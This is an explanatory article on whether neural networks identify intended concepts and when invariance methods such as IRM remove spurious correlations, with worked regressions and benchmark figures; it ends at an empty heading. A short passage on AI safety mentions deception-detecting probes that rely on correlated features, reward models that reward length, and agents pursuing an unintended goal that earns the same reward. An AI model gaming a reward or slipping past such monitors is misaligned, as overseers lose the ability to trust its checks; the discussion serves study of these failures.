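# Identifiability of Learned Concepts and Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Deep Networks

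## What identifying a concept means and what a spurious correlation is

A deep neural network that classifies images or sentences first computes an internal description of each input, then assigns a class based on that description. Two questions about such networks have separate literatures. One is whether the internal description captures the concepts a person would name, such as the species of a bird, and whether the data are enough to guarantee that it does. Statisticians treat this as a problem of identifiability. The other is whether the network relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the second problem, is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture.

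### The classifier and its training

A classifier has two parts. The first turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called the representation. The second, the last layer, linearly maps the representation to one score per class, $Wh(x)+b$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A concept is a property of the input that a person could name and that varies across the data, such as bird species or background.

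Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts both parts together to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{h,W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(Wh(x_i)+b,\;y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score of the correct class falls behind the others. Concepts do not appear in the formula, and the representation affects the penalty only through the scores it produces. The formula penalizes an error on a rare kind of image no more than an error on a common one.

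### Waterbirds

Much of the research on spurious correlations uses one artificial set of photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two existing collections. They cut birds out of the Caltech-UCSD photographs, which come with a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenery from a collection called Places. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, puffins, mallards) got the label "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water scenery was ocean or lake, the land scenery bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the birds of each type sit on the matching scenery:

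| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which swaps the counts for the two bird labels in its text. The correct order is clear from Sagawa and colleagues, who state that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.

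Each cell of the table is a group of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The bird is the core feature because its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. The background is the spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in all of those settings. A rule that uses only the background gets 3,498 + 1,057 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%), but gets every image in the other two groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups, which is zero for this rule.

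Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on these images using standard training. It fitted the training set perfectly and scored 97.3% on average at test time, but 60.0% on its worst group. The test set puts half of each bird type on each background so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The 97.3% average weights each group by its share of the training data. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that the test set has 5,794 images.

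The 60% depends on the training settings, and a worst-group figure for standard training means little without them. When the same team used a penalty on large weights ten thousand times the usual one, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, and with early stopping it fell to 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% on the worst group with standard training.

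An environment is a source of data with its own relation between the spurious features and the label. The Waterbirds training set, where bird and scenery match 95% of the time, is one environment, and the test set, where they match half the time, is another. Going from the first to the second is a distribution shift. In other benchmarks, the label and the spurious feature are hair colour and gender, or contradiction and negation words.

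### What identifiability means

To a statistician a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of its parameters $\theta$. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when two parameter values that produce the same distribution of data have to be equal:

$$P_{\theta_1}=P_{\theta_2}\ \Longrightarrow\ \theta_1=\theta_2$$

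A coin toss illustrates identifiability. If a coin comes up heads with probability $\theta$, we can estimate $\theta$ accurately from enough tosses. Suppose a program instead draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" when the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so we can't distinguish these two cases however many results we collect.

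Strict equality is usually too much to ask of a neural network, so the working definition is looser: two models that give the same data distribution must agree up to an allowed transformation. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, state a version that compares a network with the truth. Concepts $z$ produce an input $x=g(z)$, and the representation identifies the concepts up to a class of transformations if $h(g(z))=T(z)$ for some $T$ in that class. Everything then hangs on how large the class is. For two concepts $z_1$ and $z_2$ the usual levels are these:

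| Allowed transformation | A representation it permits | What remains true of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | $(z_1+z_2^3,\ z_2)$ | The information is all there, perhaps in a form only a non-linear decoder can read |
| Linear map, with a shift | $(z_1+z_2,\ z_1-z_2)$ | A linear probe can recover each concept, but one coordinate may mix several |
| Separate non-linear map for each concept | $(z_1^3,\ e^{z_2})$ | Each coordinate follows one concept, on a distorted scale |
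| Reordering and rescaling | $(-2z_2,\ 0.5z_1)$ | Each coordinate follows one concept, in unknown units and with unknown sign |
| None (exact) | $(z_1,\ z_2)$ | Coordinates and concepts coincide |

Neither the linear level in the table nor the one below it contains the other, so the levels are not strictly ordered. Their names also vary between papers, so readers have to check what a claim of "strong identifiability" means. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, reserve the term for the exact case. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses it for identifiability up to reordering, rescaling and shifts, and uses "weak" for identifiability up to any linear mixture.

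*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines near-identifiability as agreement between independent retrainings of one model, up to a simple class of transformations such as linear maps or rigid motions. This agreement is useful and easier to check than agreement with the true concepts, because nobody needs to know what those concepts are. But it doesn't show that the model has separated them, since two training runs can produce perfectly matching representations that both blend the bird with the background.

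### Why data alone can leave the axes undetermined

Let $z_1$ measure how much a bird looks like a waterbird and $z_2$ how watery the scenery is. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so $(u_1,u_2)$ has the same distribution as $(z_1,z_2)$. A scatter plot of the points is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

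Suppose a linear map $A$ produces the images, so $x=Az$. If $R$ is the rotation, then $x=(AR^{-1})(Rz)$ too. One coordinate of $z$ represents the bird, while each coordinate of $Rz$ mixes bird and scenery equally. Both descriptions produce the same images with the same frequencies, so we cannot tell them apart however many images we collect.

The ambiguity arises because the distribution is round. If each concept is instead a fair coin with values −1 and 1, the four possible points form a square, and the same rotation moves them to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero, the other is zero. Someone who knows that the true concepts are independent can therefore reject the rotated axes. Independent component analysis, a method for unmixing signals, uses this idea. *Foundations of Independent Component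 Analysis* (2026) lists the ambiguities that remain: the order of the components, their scale and a constant shift.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved a general rule behind both cases. The ambiguities of a model are exactly the transformations that its family of generating maps and its family of concept distributions both permit. Linear generating maps permit any linear remixing, while a fixed standard normal distribution permits only transformations that preserve it, so only rotations and reflections satisfy both. Shrinking either family reduces the ambiguity, and enlarging one can increase it. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that if the generating map can be any nonlinear function, independence no longer determines the concepts without extra information, such as the order of observations in time. In Waterbirds, the concepts are not even independent. Bird type and background, coded as −1 and 1, have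 a correlation of 0.87 in the training counts.

How much of this matters depends on the use. Xi and Bloem-Reddy ask whether a task gives the same output for every model that fits the data equally well. Classification meets this criterion when a rotation $R$ is applied to the representation $h$, because the last layer's weights $W$ can be changed to cancel the rotation: $Wh=(WR^{-1})(Rh)$. Labeling coordinate 1 "the bird" does not meet it, because a rotation can change what that coordinate represents.

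### Two questions, four cases

Whether a representation separates the concepts is a separate question from whether the classifier relies on the shortcut, and the rotated axes give a small example of all four combinations. Here "identified" means identified up to reordering and rescaling, and a positive score means "waterbird". The test image is a waterbird in a forest, with $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1.5$, so $u_1=1.77$ and $u_2=-0.35$.

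| | Shortcut not used | Shortcut used |
|---|---|---|
| **Concepts identified:** assumptions fix the axes, coordinates are $z_1, z_2$ | Weights (1, 0). Score 1.0, correct | Weights (1, 1). Score −0.5, wrong |
| **Concepts not identified:** axes free, training happened to give $u_1, u_2$ | Weights (0.71, 0.71). Score 1.0, correct | Weights (0, 1.41). Score −0.5, wrong |

The two classifiers in each column agree on every possible image, so no accuracy measure, including worst-group accuracy, can distinguish them. The bottom right cell is the most likely to mislead an observer. Its classifier decides using only the coordinate $u_2$, which is high for waterbirds on water, so an observer who looked hastily at the common images would call that coordinate "waterbird".

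Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves that a property of the representation can be inferred from the predictions only if every admissible pair of representation and last layer that yields those predictions shares the property. This condition can easily fail. If we append any extra quantity to the representation and give it zero weight in the last layer, the predictions stay the same even though the representation now contains that quantity.

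Trained networks also show that the presence of a concept and reliance on it come apart. The network of Kirichenko and colleagues that scored 73.8% on its worst group reached 93.7% when they replaced the scenery with plain grey. It had a good representation of the bird and still let the background sway it, which is what makes last-layer retraining a plausible repair. (Their network started from weights already fitted to ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so some of its knowledge of birds may be older than its training on Waterbirds.)

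Removing background information does not necessarily make a network more robust. Sevetlidis trained Waterbirds networks under several constraints, with ten runs each. One constraint, a deterministic bottleneck, reduced the representation to about two effective dimensions. The accuracy with which a linear probe recovered the background fell from 88.7% to 82.1%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 59.0% to 55.2%. Runs of the same method differed by around ten points, so the drop in worst-group accuracy is not evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

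### Who decides that a correlation is spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and chance or a common cause explains the link. Machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 in depth and found four other criteria: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it causes harm.

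These criteria conflict. Tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable and could be used to predict tides. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive because people target those groups. This correlation is dependable too, but a toxicity filter that relies on it will flag harmless mentions of those groups. Similarly, a résumé screener that perfectly reproduces human recruiters' decisions will also reproduce their prejudices.

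Even generalisation, which seems the most objective of the criteria, depends on the choice of distributions. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold under every conceivable distribution, all correlations would be spurious. Waterbirds relies on a similarly arbitrary choice. Its makers treated the background as irrelevant to the label, although a birdwatcher at a lake should take the lake into account. Defining a spurious feature by "every setting of interest" at least makes the choice explicit. Whoever evaluates the model has to list the settings, which cannot be determined from the training data.

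### Stand-ins for the intended concept in AI safety

Safety work often depends on a network having learned a particular concept, but a network that has learned a correlated feature instead can pass the same tests. Some monitors use linear probes to detect concepts such as deception in a model's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that such probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that only correlate with it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that triggers the Spanish masculine article could represent "doctor" or "male". The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor" but not if it represents "male", and only sentences from outside the training data can show which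 it is.

A reward model learns to predict human ratings so that another model can train on its scores. It can fail in the same way if good answers in its data also tend to be long. So can an agent whose training never separates the goal its designers intended from another goal that earns the same reward. Memory can also cause this failure. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes agents whose stored experiences correlate with the right action only because both share a common cause.

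Research on identifiability and research on shortcuts have mostly proceeded separately. AI-CURE, an EU-funded Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowship in Copenhagen, is an attempt to join them. According to its entry on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the plan is to extend identifiability results from neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, to neural representations in general. It also includes a causal theory of distribution shifts, intended to yield provable conditions for robustness, and a single benchmark for comparing remedies. The entry gives no results. Its promise of "sure-proof" mitigation is ambitious, given how heavily each guarantee above depended on assumptions that the data could not confirm.

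## Checking whether the data single out the right feature in a linear model

Data from a single environment, such as the Waterbirds training set, can show that two features both predict the label, but not which of them will still predict it in other environments. Adding data from a second environment may show which one will, and for linear models there are exact conditions for when this works.

### One regression in two environments

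Take a core feature $x_c$ and a noise term $e$, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a number, and the spurious feature is a noisy copy of it:

$$y=x_c+e,\qquad x_s=a\,y+n,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(n)=0.25$$

The strength $a$ depends on the environment, and everything else stays fixed.

Suppose first that $a=1$. The regression has direct access to $x_c$, so only $e$ remains to be estimated. Subtracting $x_c$ from $x_s$ leaves $e+n$, which has variance 1.25, and $e$ accounts for 1 of that. The best linear guess of $e$ is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the difference:

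$$\hat y=x_c+0.8\,(x_s-x_c)=0.2\,x_c+0.8\,x_s$$

The mean squared error is 0.2, against 1.0 for a prediction from $x_c$ alone. While $a$ stays at 1, no linear predictor does better.

If $a$ changes to −1 and the fitted weights stay the same, the prediction is off by $1.6x_c+1.8e-0.8n$, so the error is 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96. Always predicting zero would give an error of 2. The predictor that uses $x_c$ alone still has an error of 1.0.

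The first environment gives no warning of this. A second one with $a=0.5$ does. In general least squares puts $0.25/(a^2+0.25)$ on $x_c$ and $a/(a^2+0.25)$ on $x_s$, which gives:

| Features in the regression | Coefficients at $a=1$ | Error | Coefficients at $a=0.5$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_c$ | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| $x_s$ | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| $x_c$ and $x_s$ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.5 |

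Only the regression on $x_c$ has the same coefficient in both environments. Pooling the data removes this evidence, because it comes from comparing the environments. Least squares on the pooled data gives weights of 0.4 and 0.8, and its error at $a=-1$ is still 5.36.

Giving up $x_s$ raises the error in the first environment from 0.2 to 1.0. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, describe the same tradeoff for photographs of cows and camels, where the animal matches its usual background 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Ignoring the background is best in an environment where the two never match, but it can reduce accuracy where they match more than half the time.

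A second environment can also fail to help. With $a=1$ and $a=0.125$, regressing on $x_s$ alone gives a coefficient of 0.89 in both environments, so $x_s$ passes the check just as $x_c$ does. Gu and colleagues give a similar example with strengths of 0.5 and 2. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has to exclude such cases by assumption. One of its three identifiability conditions is that spurious predictors never exactly compensate for omitted core predictors.

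Comparing errors as well as coefficients across environments would rule out $x_s$ here, because its error is 0.22 in one environment and 1.78 in the other. But if the label noise differs between environments, the right feature's error will differ too, and this test will also reject it.

### From single features to an invariant subspace

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison into a general method. It tests each subset of the features, keeps the subsets whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and reports the features common to all the subsets it kept.

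On the worked example, this method returns no features. The label has mean 0 and variance 2 in both environments, so the empty subset passes, and its intersection with $\{x_c\}$ is empty. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) explains this result by splitting the usual requirement of "sufficiently diverse" environments into two conditions that can fail separately. The environments must disturb the label's effects, or subsets containing those effects will pass, and they must also disturb its causes, or subsets that omit a cause will pass. Changing $a$ meets only the first condition. If a third environment raises the variance of $x_c$ to 4, the variance of the label rises to 5, the empty subset fails, and the method returns $x_c$.

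Even when both conditions hold, several subsets pass. Patel proves that these are exactly the subsets that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. A passing subset can therefore include an irrelevant feature, such as the day of the week, and the smallest passing subset contains only the direct causes.

In a neural network the core feature is seldom a single coordinate, so searching through subsets of coordinates is not enough. We can search for directions instead. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, split the $d$-dimensional input space into two perpendicular parts, $V_{\text{inv}}$ with $k$ dimensions and $V_{\text{sp}}$ with $d-k$. Given the $V_{\text{inv}}$ part of the input, the label has the same distribution in every environment. The $V_{\text{sp}}$ part varies with the environment even when the $V_{\text{inv}}$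 part does not. The task is to recover $V_{\text{inv}}$ from samples. In the worked example, $d=2$, $k=1$ and $V_{\text{inv}}$ is the $x_c$ axis.

Success at this task identifies the core features only up to linear mixing with one another. This is enough to build a robust predictor, but not to tell which direction corresponds to "beak" and which to "webbed feet".

### Invariant risk minimisation

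Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a training objective that looks for such a representation directly. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, asks for a representation $h$ on which one last layer $w$ is the best possible choice in every environment at once. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{h,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ h)\ \text{ for every } e$$

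The constraint contains a separate optimisation for each environment, which makes the problem very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. It treats the whole network as one function $f$, multiplies the output by a number $w$, and penalises any environment in which moving $w$ away from 1 would reduce the loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

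In the worked example, the pooled fit, $0.4x_c+0.8x_s$, violates the constraint because its best multiplier is 0.89 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second. Its errors add up to 0.80 and its squared slopes to 0.46, so its objective is $0.80+0.46\lambda$. The core feature $x_c$ alone has an objective of 2.0 with no penalty, which is lower than the pooled fit's only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.6.

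Increasing $\lambda$ does not ensure that the model selects $x_c$ alone, because a worse predictor also satisfies the constraint. For $-0.5x_c+1.0x_s$, the best multiplier is exactly 1 in both environments. Its errors are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2.0, the same total as for $x_c$ alone, so the objective does not distinguish between the two predictors. At $a=-1$, the error of this mixture is 10.5, well above the 5.96 of ordinary least squares. The same tie appears for any pair of different strengths that are not exact opposites. A third environment with a different strength removes it, because this mixture satisfies the constraint only when $2a^2-3a+1=0$, whose only solutions are 1 and 0.5. This agrees with a theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, who ask for $d-r+d/r$ environments when the learned representation has $r$ independent dimensions. Here $d=2$ and $r=1$, which gives 2 − 1 + 2 =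 3 environments.

The best-known experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) used only two training environments. Its dataset, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits labelled "0 to 4" or "5 to 9", with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour disagrees with the resulting label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 75% that a classifier using only digit shape could reach with the flipped labels.

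### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this success should be expected. In their model the label is −1 or 1, and each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean is the label times some number. For core features that number is the same everywhere, while for the $d_e$ spurious features it depends on the environment. If the features reach the network through a linear map, and with $E$ training environments, the result is a sharp threshold:

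- If $E>d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases every linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint (and is not constant) ignores the spurious features.
- If $E\le d_e$, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the best predictor built on core features. Minimising the objective perfectly therefore gives the wrong answer.

IRM can fail to exclude spurious features when there are too few environments. Let scenery and lighting be spurious features with unit variance. Their means are 2 and 1 times the label in the first environment, and 1 and 2 times the label in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has a mean of 3 times the label in both environments, so IRM accepts the sum as stable. A third environment where both means are 2 times the label would rule out the sum, because its mean there is 4 times the label.

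Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three core and six spurious features. The core features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like standard training and failed badly when they reversed the spurious correlations. A few runs did succeed at exactly six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. With more than six, IRM came close to the ideal predictor. They also had to tune $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully to keep training from collapsing to the standard solution.

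The threshold applies to the IRM objective, and other methods can work with fewer environments. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) gives two fast algorithms for a similar model, one of which needs a fixed number of environments regardless of the number of spurious features. Its sequel, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), uses the differences among several classes to reduce the requirement to roughly the number of spurious features divided by the number of classes, plus one. For regression, the requirement is one more than the number of spurious features. These reductions depend on the assumed form of the data, which is hard to check in a trained network.

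IRMv1, the practical penalty, has a further problem because it is based on a version of IRM that allows only a linear last layer. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, tested this version on Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, digit and colour. The digit disagreed with the label 10% of the time. The colour disagreed 20% or 25% of the time in training and 90% at test. The linear version had a test loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for standard training and 0.18 for the full IRM objective. Infinitely many training environments would not fix this. All three predictors rely mainly on the digit and assign the same classes, so their accuracy is identical and the higher loss comes from the model's confidence.

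### Why the guarantee breaks down for non-linear networks

Given enough training environments, a linear model trained with IRM uses only the core features. For a network that can compute any function, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has a low IRM penalty but still fails on data unlike the training data. They draw a ball around the spurious features' mean in each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. The predictor uses only core features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features with the weights that standard training would choose.

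The penalty depends only on training data, almost none of which lies outside the balls. In their simplified theorem the fraction outside is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=2$ this is about 4 in a million, so an ordinary data set would probably contain no example that distinguishes this predictor from the ideal one. A test environment whose mean lies well away from the training means falls almost entirely outside the balls, and there the predictor is simply the standard one. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets more than about 97% of the test inputs wrong.

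The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. On Colored MNIST, which is not linear, training evidently did not. The outcome depends largely on which features the training procedure tends to use when several would satisfy the objective. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based on the IRM penalty alone, unless the training environments nearly cover the conditions in which the model will be used. When they do, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, standard training should do about as well.

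### Measuring how much the environments differ

Counting environments is a crude measure, since ten nearly identical ones may carry less information than two very different ones. Zhou and colleagues replace the count with two quantities. Their clearest results concern a model close to the worked example, with $d-k$ spurious features that are noisy multiples of the label:

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}\,Y+\text{noise}$$

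The first quantity is the separation parameter $\gamma$. In general, it measures how much the expected value of a spurious feature, given the core features, changes between environments. In this model, with the core signal scaled to variance 1, it is the largest change in any one entry of $\mu^{(e)}$. The worked example has $\gamma=1-0.5=0.5$. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in all environments, the environments are identical and no amount of data can identify $V_{\text{inv}}$.

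A positive $\gamma$ shows only that some feature moves. The second quantity, the environment-difference matrix, covers all directions:

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$, $\lambda_{\min}(\mathcal F)$, measures the movement in the direction that moves least. For scenery and lighting, with multiples (2, 1) and (1, 2), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, even though $\gamma=1$ looks adequate. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is the sum of the two features, the same combination that fooled IRM. Adding the environment (2, 2) changes the eigenvalues to 3 and 1.

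Zhou and colleagues prove that, apart from rare exact cancellations, $V_{\text{inv}}$ is identifiable whenever $\mathcal F$ has full rank, $d-k$. Since $E$ environments give a rank of at most $E-1$, full rank requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. Two are enough for the worked example, where IRM needed three, because the criterion compares the whole distribution of the label, not just its average, and so rejects the mixture $-0.5x_c+1.0x_s$, whose error changes from 0.5 to 1.5. A real network can require impractically many environments. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 dimensions, so full rank would take around two thousand if the core subspace is small. Full rank is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation is confined to a few directions.

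### How much data recovery takes

Identifiability concerns unlimited data. For finite data Zhou and colleagues measure the distance between the estimated and the true subspace, which for two lines at an angle $\varphi$ has a square of $2\sin^2\varphi$. With $n$ samples from each of $|E|$ environments, and diversity held above some fixed level, the best achievable squared distance is proportional to

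$$\frac{k(d-k)}{n\,|E|}$$

The numerator is the number of parameters needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. The result assumes that the invariance criterion gets worse at a steady rate as the estimate moves away from the truth, and it does not prove that a given problem meets this assumption.

When diversity is low, the data requirement rises steeply. If $\lambda_{\min}(\mathcal F)$ is at least of the order of $\gamma^2$, so that no direction lags far behind, there is a critical sample size per environment:

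$$n^{*}\ \propto\ \frac{k(d-k)}{|E|\,\gamma^{2}}$$

Well below $n^*$, every estimator has a large error in the worst case. Above $n^*$, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/(n|E|\gamma^2)$, so halving $\gamma$, the difference between environments, quadruples the data needed. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so the formula can be used to compare two plans for collecting data, but not to determine whether, for instance, 3,000 images will suffice.

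### Identifiable but hard to compute

Even with enough data, finding the right feature may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with one core direction, which combines a few entries in a long list of numbers, and one spurious feature whose strength varies between environments. An exhaustive search over directions finds the core one from a moderate number of samples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is intractable. They motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, in which the task is to find a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network, but they do not derive it from that problem.

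Removing the spurious correlation is easy in the construction, although the title of their paper suggests that it is the hard part. The spurious feature can be identified by its changing covariance with the label. Finding the core direction among the remaining numbers is hard, and would be even without the spurious feature.

Gu and colleagues study a problem closer to this check, which is to decide from the exact covariances in two environments whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The problem stays hard when the correct set is identifiable and when every wrong set is clearly wrong.

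Both results concern the worst case. In easy cases, such as the worked example, the core features keep a stable correlation with the label across environments and the spurious ones do not, so computing each feature's correlation with the label in each environment is enough to tell them apart.

### What the experiments support

Zhou and colleagues ran their synthetic tests with 4 environments and 20 features, 4 of them core. They scored each method by the fraction of its four picks that were core features. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the score from 0.20, the level expected from random picks, to 1.00. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 0.70 to 1.00, and raising the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold increased it from 0.75 to 0.93. On instances designed to contain many near-invariant decoys, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive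 search. These results fit the theory well, which is expected because the data were generated from the theory's own model.

The tests on images are harder to interpret. Besides Colored MNIST and Waterbirds they include CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature. Group DRO, the third method, minimises the loss of the worst group and needs to know each example's group. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

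| Low diversity → high diversity | Standard training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | – |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means the experimenters cut the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0.0. This removes most of the shortcut, which should help any method, including one that ignores environments. Standard training gained the most, and IRM's lead over it shrank from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds. If the gain had come from better information about which feature is invariant, IRM's lead should have grown.

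Colored MNIST is the fairer test, because "low" diversity there means that colour has the same relation to the label in both training environments. In that case, comparing the environments should in theory provide no useful information, yet IRM still led by 7 points. It led by 8 points with high diversity, so most of its lead must come from something other than diversity. Data quantity had a clearer effect. At an intermediate diversity of 0.4, IRM's accuracy in the shifted environment was 10 points below that of a model trained on grey images when both had 500 examples, and 2 points below when both had 2,000.

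### Estimating diversity before blaming the algorithm

When an invariance method fails, the environments may be too similar, the data too few, or the search too hard. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking in that order, starting with an estimate called $\hat\gamma$: for each feature, compute its correlation with the label in every environment, take the highest minus the lowest, and report the median over features. With some additions that follow from the examples above, the procedure is this:

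1. Choose environments that differ for a reason, such as place, time or camera. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that random halves of a data set have the same distribution, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relation that the method is looking for.
2. Train a network in the standard way and compute $\hat\gamma$ on its representation. Features from a network trained with IRM will mislead, because successful training suppresses the variation. On Colored MNIST the estimate fell from 0.040 to 0.011 during IRM training while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%.
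3. Shuffle the environment labels and compute it again. A range can't be negative, so chance alone gives a positive value. Zhou and colleagues obtained 0.12 on Colored MNIST with no true diversity, against 0.45 with high diversity.
4. If the estimate barely exceeds the shuffled value, look for environments that differ more. More data from the same ones will add little.
5. If it is clearly higher, use the formula for $n^*$ to judge whether more data or a smaller representation would help.
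6. Suspect the algorithm only after that. If a slower and more thorough search on the same data keeps improving the result, computation is probably the bottleneck.

The estimate can err in both directions. In the worked example, the correlation of $x_c$ with the label is 0.71 in both environments, while that of $x_s$ is 0.94 in one and 0.82 in the other. The median range is only 0.06, although the two environments are enough to identify $x_c$. Conversely, a representation in which most features vary gets a high median even if one spurious feature never does, so it helps to check the range of every feature. Even the full list misses combinations such as scenery plus lighting, which only the eigenvalues of a difference matrix reveal. In a learned representation, the core directions also have eigenvalues near zero, so the matrix can show how many directions the environments expose but not whether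 the remaining ones are core.

No absolute score separates safe datasets from unsafe ones. Under strong bias, Waterbirds scored higher than CelebA (0.22 against 0.18) but had lower worst-group accuracy with IRM (74% against 82%). Correlations also measure only linear relations, and concepts that a network encodes non-linearly need different diversity conditions.

Formal tests of invariance are not an easy substitute, because they can lead someone to discard the right feature. In Patel's calibration study, two natural designs rejected truly invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and even the best design rejected them too often.

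## Predicting which of two correlated features a network will use

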